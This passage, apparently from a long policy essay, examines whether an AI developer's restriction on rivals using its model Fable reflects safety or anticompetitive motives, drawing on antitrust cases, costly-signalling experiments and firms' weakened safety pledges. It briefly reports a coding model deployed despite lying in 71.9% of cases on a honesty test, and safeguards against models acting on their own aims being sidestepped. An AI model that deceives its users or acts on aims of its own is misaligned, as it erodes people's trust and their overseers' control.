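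A refusal therefore becomes much stronger evidence that a company is trying to exclude a rival. Suppose outsiders start out thinking a brand-name company is equally likely to be acting from caution or trying to exclude a rival. Before the law, perhaps 60% of cautious companies and 90% of excluding companies would refuse to sell samples, so a refusal raises the probability of exclusion only from 50% to 60%. After the law, perhaps 5% of cautious companies would still refuse, while 40% of excluding companies would refuse and risk a lawsuit. A refusal now raises the probability to 89%. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the change should hold wherever an outsider can remove a sincere company's reasons to refuse.

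The Pink Sheet's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the FDA had by then issued 60 authorizations and denied two. So when generic companies asked, the agency nearly always found that they could test the medicine safely, although companies with poor plans may not have applied. The Pink Sheet also reports that in the first lawsuit under the act, Teva sued Amicus Therapeutics for samples of Galafold, a treatment for a rare inherited disease, and dropped the case after Amicus agreed to supply them.

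However, authorizations are not generic medicines, and these numbers don't show how much patients have saved. An article in LSIPR, a publication on life-science patents, objects that the act lets generic companies decide how much they need and perhaps ask repeatedly for more. Competitors could therefore abuse a law against false safety claims.

### The four questions and Fable 5

A court would probably not apply these rules to Anthropic's limit on frontier AI work with Fable. The limit is not an agreement with competitors, and the reasoning in Hilti would apply only if Anthropic dominated a market. The four questions can still help outsiders judge the limit.

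Anthropic has shown part of the danger. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which supports the claim that strong models speed up AI research. The restriction also assumes that Fable helps customers much more than the model that answers in its place or any other model they could buy, and that the affected customers have worse safeguards than Anthropic. Anthropic does not appear to have published evidence for either assumption, and it removed much of the most informative material from METR's November report. It could defend the June restriction as a provisional measure against a poorly understood danger. Under the trade rules, it would then have to look for better evidence and review the restriction, but six months later it has announced neither.

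The restriction is uneven. Leaving older, weaker models unrestricted makes sense if the worry is danger. It is harder to justify Anthropic's freedom to use its own models for frontier research, even with its 14-day wait, or the lack of an exemption program for careful AI developers. Outsiders also don't know how often different kinds of customers are blocked, or whether Anthropic has made private exceptions. If it has, following the Appellate Body's approach would mean asking for the reason for each one, however few there are.

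A milder rule was available in June, since Anthropic made the safeguard visible within two days of the protests. Anthropic didn't start with a visible safeguard because it needed time to build one, which is a reason of convenience more than safety. The current rule might be milder still if Anthropic admitted developers who met a safety standard, as the license clause did for Hilti's competitors.

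Under a rule modeled on the CREATES Act, Anthropic would have to supply Fable on ordinary terms to a developer whose safeguards an outside body had certified. The comparison is imperfect because a generic company needs a small amount of a medicine for a supervised test, while an AI developer would use Fable continually to build something more powerful. Even a careful developer could add to the race that Anthropic says it fears. Whether certified access would be safe enough depends on how much of the danger comes from carelessness and how much from speed, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of either.

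Least is known about what Anthropic told the authorities. Anthropic described the restriction in a public document before anyone complained, which Hilti never did, but users could not see the restriction operating. No public record appears to show that Anthropic asked a government agency beforehand whether other developers' use of Fable was dangerous, or told a competition authority that it was about to limit rivals' use of the model. Its legislative proposals came later and concern the whole industry. The government's June order on Fable followed reports about cyberattacks, which are a different danger.

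Anthropic has a better excuse than Hilti had for not going to a regulator. British officials could have banned dangerous nails, but Anthropic has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. Anthropic could still ask a government testing body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to measure how much more Fable helps frontier developers than the model that replaces it does, and agree in advance to publish the result. If the difference were small, Anthropic would struggle to keep citing safety, so a developer whose real aim was to exclude competitors would be reluctant to request the test.

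## Whether outsiders believe the signal

Publishing the result of such a test would help Anthropic only if people believed it. Unlike the employers in Spence's model, the people who judge an AI developer may have little idea what a commitment costs it, and many have already made up their minds about the company. Political scientists have run experiments on how people respond to costly signals, mostly from governments.

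### Experiments on costly threats

In December 2017, Quek gave 1,707 American adults a short story in which Country X threatens to go to war over disputed territory unless Country Z withdraws. Each participant read about one of the four kinds of cost in Quek's classification, randomly set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

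| Kind of cost | Average rating, no cost | Low cost | High cost | Gain from none to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 (could be chance) |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

High sunk costs and firmly tied hands made the threat more believable, as the theory predicts. Low costs did not, except when X could recover them by keeping its word. In the other three experiments, the low-cost threat was slightly less believable than the free one, although those differences could be due to chance. One possible reason, which Fearon had suggested, is that a half-hearted signal may show that the sender is unwilling to send a stronger one. Anthropic's 14-day wait could be read this way, because Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

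At high cost, reducible costs ended up about level with tied hands. Their large gain makes them look like the best choice, which is encouraging for the idea of a refundable bond, but much of that gain comes from a low starting point.

The four threats in the first column had no cost to X, so they should have been equally believable, yet their ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45. Only the wording differed. This 1.34-point gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments, so how a developer describes a commitment may matter as much as what the developer gives up.

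An earlier set of experiments is more discouraging. In Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), people played a game for real stakes, over the internet or in a laboratory. Some players were randomly given more reason to fight, and a player making a threat could pay to back it up. The cost was set so that, in theory, only the more determined players would pay. Those players did pay more often, so payment was evidence of determination, but opponents were just as likely to back down when no payment was made. Among players who received a threat with no payment behind it, 51% of the internet group and 56% of the laboratory group backed down.

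If a developer can persuade half its audience with a statement alone, and few more by backing it with a sacrifice, it has little reason to make the sacrifice, whether it is sincere or trying to exclude rivals.

### What people believed beforehand

Real audiences also know who is sending the signal. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so costly signals drove opinion further apart.

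Under Bayesian updating, a signal can narrow or widen the gap between a skeptic and a sympathizer, depending on how strong each thinks the evidence is. Suppose the skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is sincere, and the sympathizer thinks there is a 60% chance. The developer then does something that sincere companies are four times as likely to do as companies whose aim is to exclude others. If both accept that ratio, the skeptic moves to 50% and the sympathizer to 86%, so the gap narrows from 40 points to 36. If the skeptic explains most of the signal away and uses a ratio of 1.25, while the sympathizer still uses four, the skeptic moves only to 24% and the gap widens to 62 points.

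Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Sunk-cost and tied-hands signals both persuaded the politicians, as they did the public. But how credible a politician found a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than on their military or political experience.

Group discussion may not help either. In a large experiment by Kertzer and co-authors, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's determination than individuals did, and revised them less when they received new information. A regulator's staff or a campaign group might likewise hold on to a first impression longer than its members would on their own.

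Gestures of restraint are also harder to make credible than hostile ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, reports that people saw the mobilization of a small part of an army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some of that caution is reasonable, since troops can return, just as a developer can resume a delayed training run. Critics took less than two days to draw a conclusion about motive from the hidden safeguard in Fable, and Anthropic should expect its concessions to change opinions more slowly.

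### From states to companies

None of these experiments involved a company. Quek's participants judged whether a country would carry out a threat, whereas outsiders want to know why a developer is restricting its model. The Iran experiments are closer to the developer's case because they were about reassurance from a party many people distrusted.

Quek also told participants exactly how much the signal cost, on a scale they could see. Outsiders get no such figure for a six-week training delay, so real signals from companies could persuade people less than those in the experiment. On the other hand, a competition authority can spend months on a case and demand documents, while someone answering a survey about Country X has little reason to think hard. The exact effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to AI. The influence of prior beliefs should carry over better, because it appeared among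 both politicians and the public, and people hold strong prior beliefs about Anthropic.

Some of those beliefs rest on the company's record. A public pledge constrains a developer only if breaking it would hurt the developer more than keeping it, and outsiders learn how much breaking a pledge hurts by watching what happens to companies that break theirs.

Suppose a developer would lose 12 by keeping a pledge, and outsiders think it equally likely that it would lose 20 or only 5 by breaking it. They also think companies drop 20% of their pledges when the penalty is large and 90% when it is small. After they see a pledge dropped, their estimate of the chance that the penalty is large falls from 50% to 18%. The next pledge is then much less convincing, even if the developer means it. Other developers' pledges may also become less convincing, because they depend on the same customers, investors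 and officials to punish a breach.

### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards lagged behind its models.

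The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February without that pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes the company's two main reasons. The first was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less responsible companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deceive itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger enormously expensive safeguards or a pause.

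Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of the policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase fairly describes what the company gave up, which was the binding commitment that had made the old pledge informative.

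Anthropic's pledge always allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second extended this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that many people nevertheless took the pledge as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

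Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and, in return, promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it used only internally. It also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards where the cost was similar. Under the old policy, Anthropic had planned to require itself to protect its models against theft by the most capable governments, but the new policy made this a recommendation for the whole industry.

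Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep. They still thought Anthropic could have made commitments that were easier to keep, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. They also thought that if Anthropic believed only collective action would work, it should have pushed harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposals partly address the complaint about regulation.

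Gallagher is harsher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on records kept by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher accepts that a company pausing alone would fall behind its competitors, and concludes that companies shouldn't write their own rules. Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

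Gallagher's most telling point is that the law can enforce only some of a developer's promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy it, and that document attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The detailed policy remained voluntary, so legal penalties applied only to breaches of the thinner document. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in in less than half an hour.

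Dropping the pledge is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive for restricting rivals. A company that sincerely thought pausing alone would make the world more dangerous would drop it, and so would one that feared losing sales. The timing slightly favors Anthropic, because a cynical company could have kept taking credit for a popular promise until it had to act on it. However, Anthropic may have expected to face that soon.

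Anthropic evidently withstood the commercial penalty, since it went public nine months later at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. More of the harm may be coming now, when it needs people to believe its newer commitments.

### Other companies' promises

Anthropic's competitors have also made it harder for outsiders to trust a pledge. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release and protect their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed, using a detailed rubric based on the commitments and giving credit for conduct that each company had publicly disclosed.

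OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may have had good security for its weights and kept quiet about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. But a promise does little to commit a company if outsiders can't tell whether it was kept.

Vague wording can also let companies avoid their own safety commitments. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's own framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two analysts found no ambiguity, including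 Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who commented on the summer's training pauses.

xAI's case was plainer. Its framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. If a company can interpret its promise after the fact, even an attentive audience will struggle to establish that it broke one.

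### The divided reception of 2026

By autumn, people were judging Anthropic's conduct against this record, and they disagreed about what was wrong with it.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it calls dangerous, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They also wrote that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". Anthropic published and explained the February change, so "quietly" describes it poorly, though the signatories may have meant other changes.

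The Center for AI Safety's release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the coalition rare. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, in *AISN #86*. Nolan reported that protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, and that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them.

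All this happened before Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November, so it can't show how campaigners reacted to that announcement. Some signatories run AI companies or helped found them, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, so outsiders can fairly ask about their motives too.

Officials who suspected regulatory capture already had a different view of the danger. David Sacks told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' job (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Anyone who thinks the danger is small will find it hard to believe that a well-informed company restricts its rivals because of it. In the but-for test's terms, such a person assumes that *S* is close to zero and attributes the restriction to *C*. In December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges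 Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's newest proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Outside experts were kinder about the pauses themselves. Adler welcomed the summer's pauses but wanted verifiable ones, and also told Nolan that companies should use the time for serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked for the next pause to come before an incident instead of after one. Anthropic's November delay met Roon's request, if Amodei's account of it is right, but it didn't meet Adler's call for verifiable pauses, because Anthropic alone decides whether the work is good enough by January.

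### What would change their minds

Experts like Adler should be the easiest to satisfy. Anthropic could publish its conditions for pausing and for resuming, and let METR's staff in its offices confirm that it had followed them.

Sacks and others who suspect capture have doubts about the danger and about Anthropic's motive. A government laboratory's tests could address the doubts about the danger. To address those about its motive, Anthropic could support a version of its proposed law that took away its own competitive gain. It could also slow down without asking for anything, and Sacks said in September that companies were free to do roughly that. Anthropic did slow down in November, but Amodei announced it in the same essay that asked for legislation, and Sacks called the plan capture. The delay might have impressed officials more without the request.

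Campaigners would probably need to see Anthropic stop using its models to build more capable ones, in a way outsiders could check. Even that might not satisfy everyone who signed the statement. A verified halt might win over Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. It would be unlikely to please Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement that wants technology to advance faster. Opening Fable to every AI developer might please Verdon but not Soares.

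The same action can even move two reasonable audiences in opposite directions. Suppose a campaigner thinks 80% of sincere developers would lobby for a strict law, but only 40% of those trying to shut out rivals would, because the law would bind them too. An official thinks a sincere developer would usually just slow down, so only 30% would lobby, compared with 90% of those trying to shut out rivals. If both initially see a 50% chance that a developer is sincere, news that it lobbied raises the campaigner's estimate to 67% and lowers the official's to 25%. Spending more on lobbying won't resolve their disagreement, because they expect different behavior from each kind of developer.

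A divided audience also weakens the incentive to send a signal. In the worked example about giving up research, a sincere developer gained 9 from being believed and lost 5 by making the commitment, after allowing for the risk avoided. If half the audience will never believe it, the gain falls to 4.5 and the sincere developer refuses to commit, just as an excluding developer would. Skeptics would then see no company making a real sacrifice and feel that they had been right.

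A developer can avoid some of this by choosing the audience that matters for each restriction. For a proposed law, that means legislators and the smaller companies it would bind. For the limit on Fable, it means the researchers whose requests Anthropic diverts, and perhaps a competition authority. A restraint on the developer's own research would probably have the widest appeal, if its terms were fixed in advance, an outside evaluator checked it and the developer didn't attach a request for a law. Officials would have little reason to call it regulatory capture, and Adler would have something to verify. Campaigners would still judge it by how much research it stopped, and people who think the danger is hype could still call it advertising.
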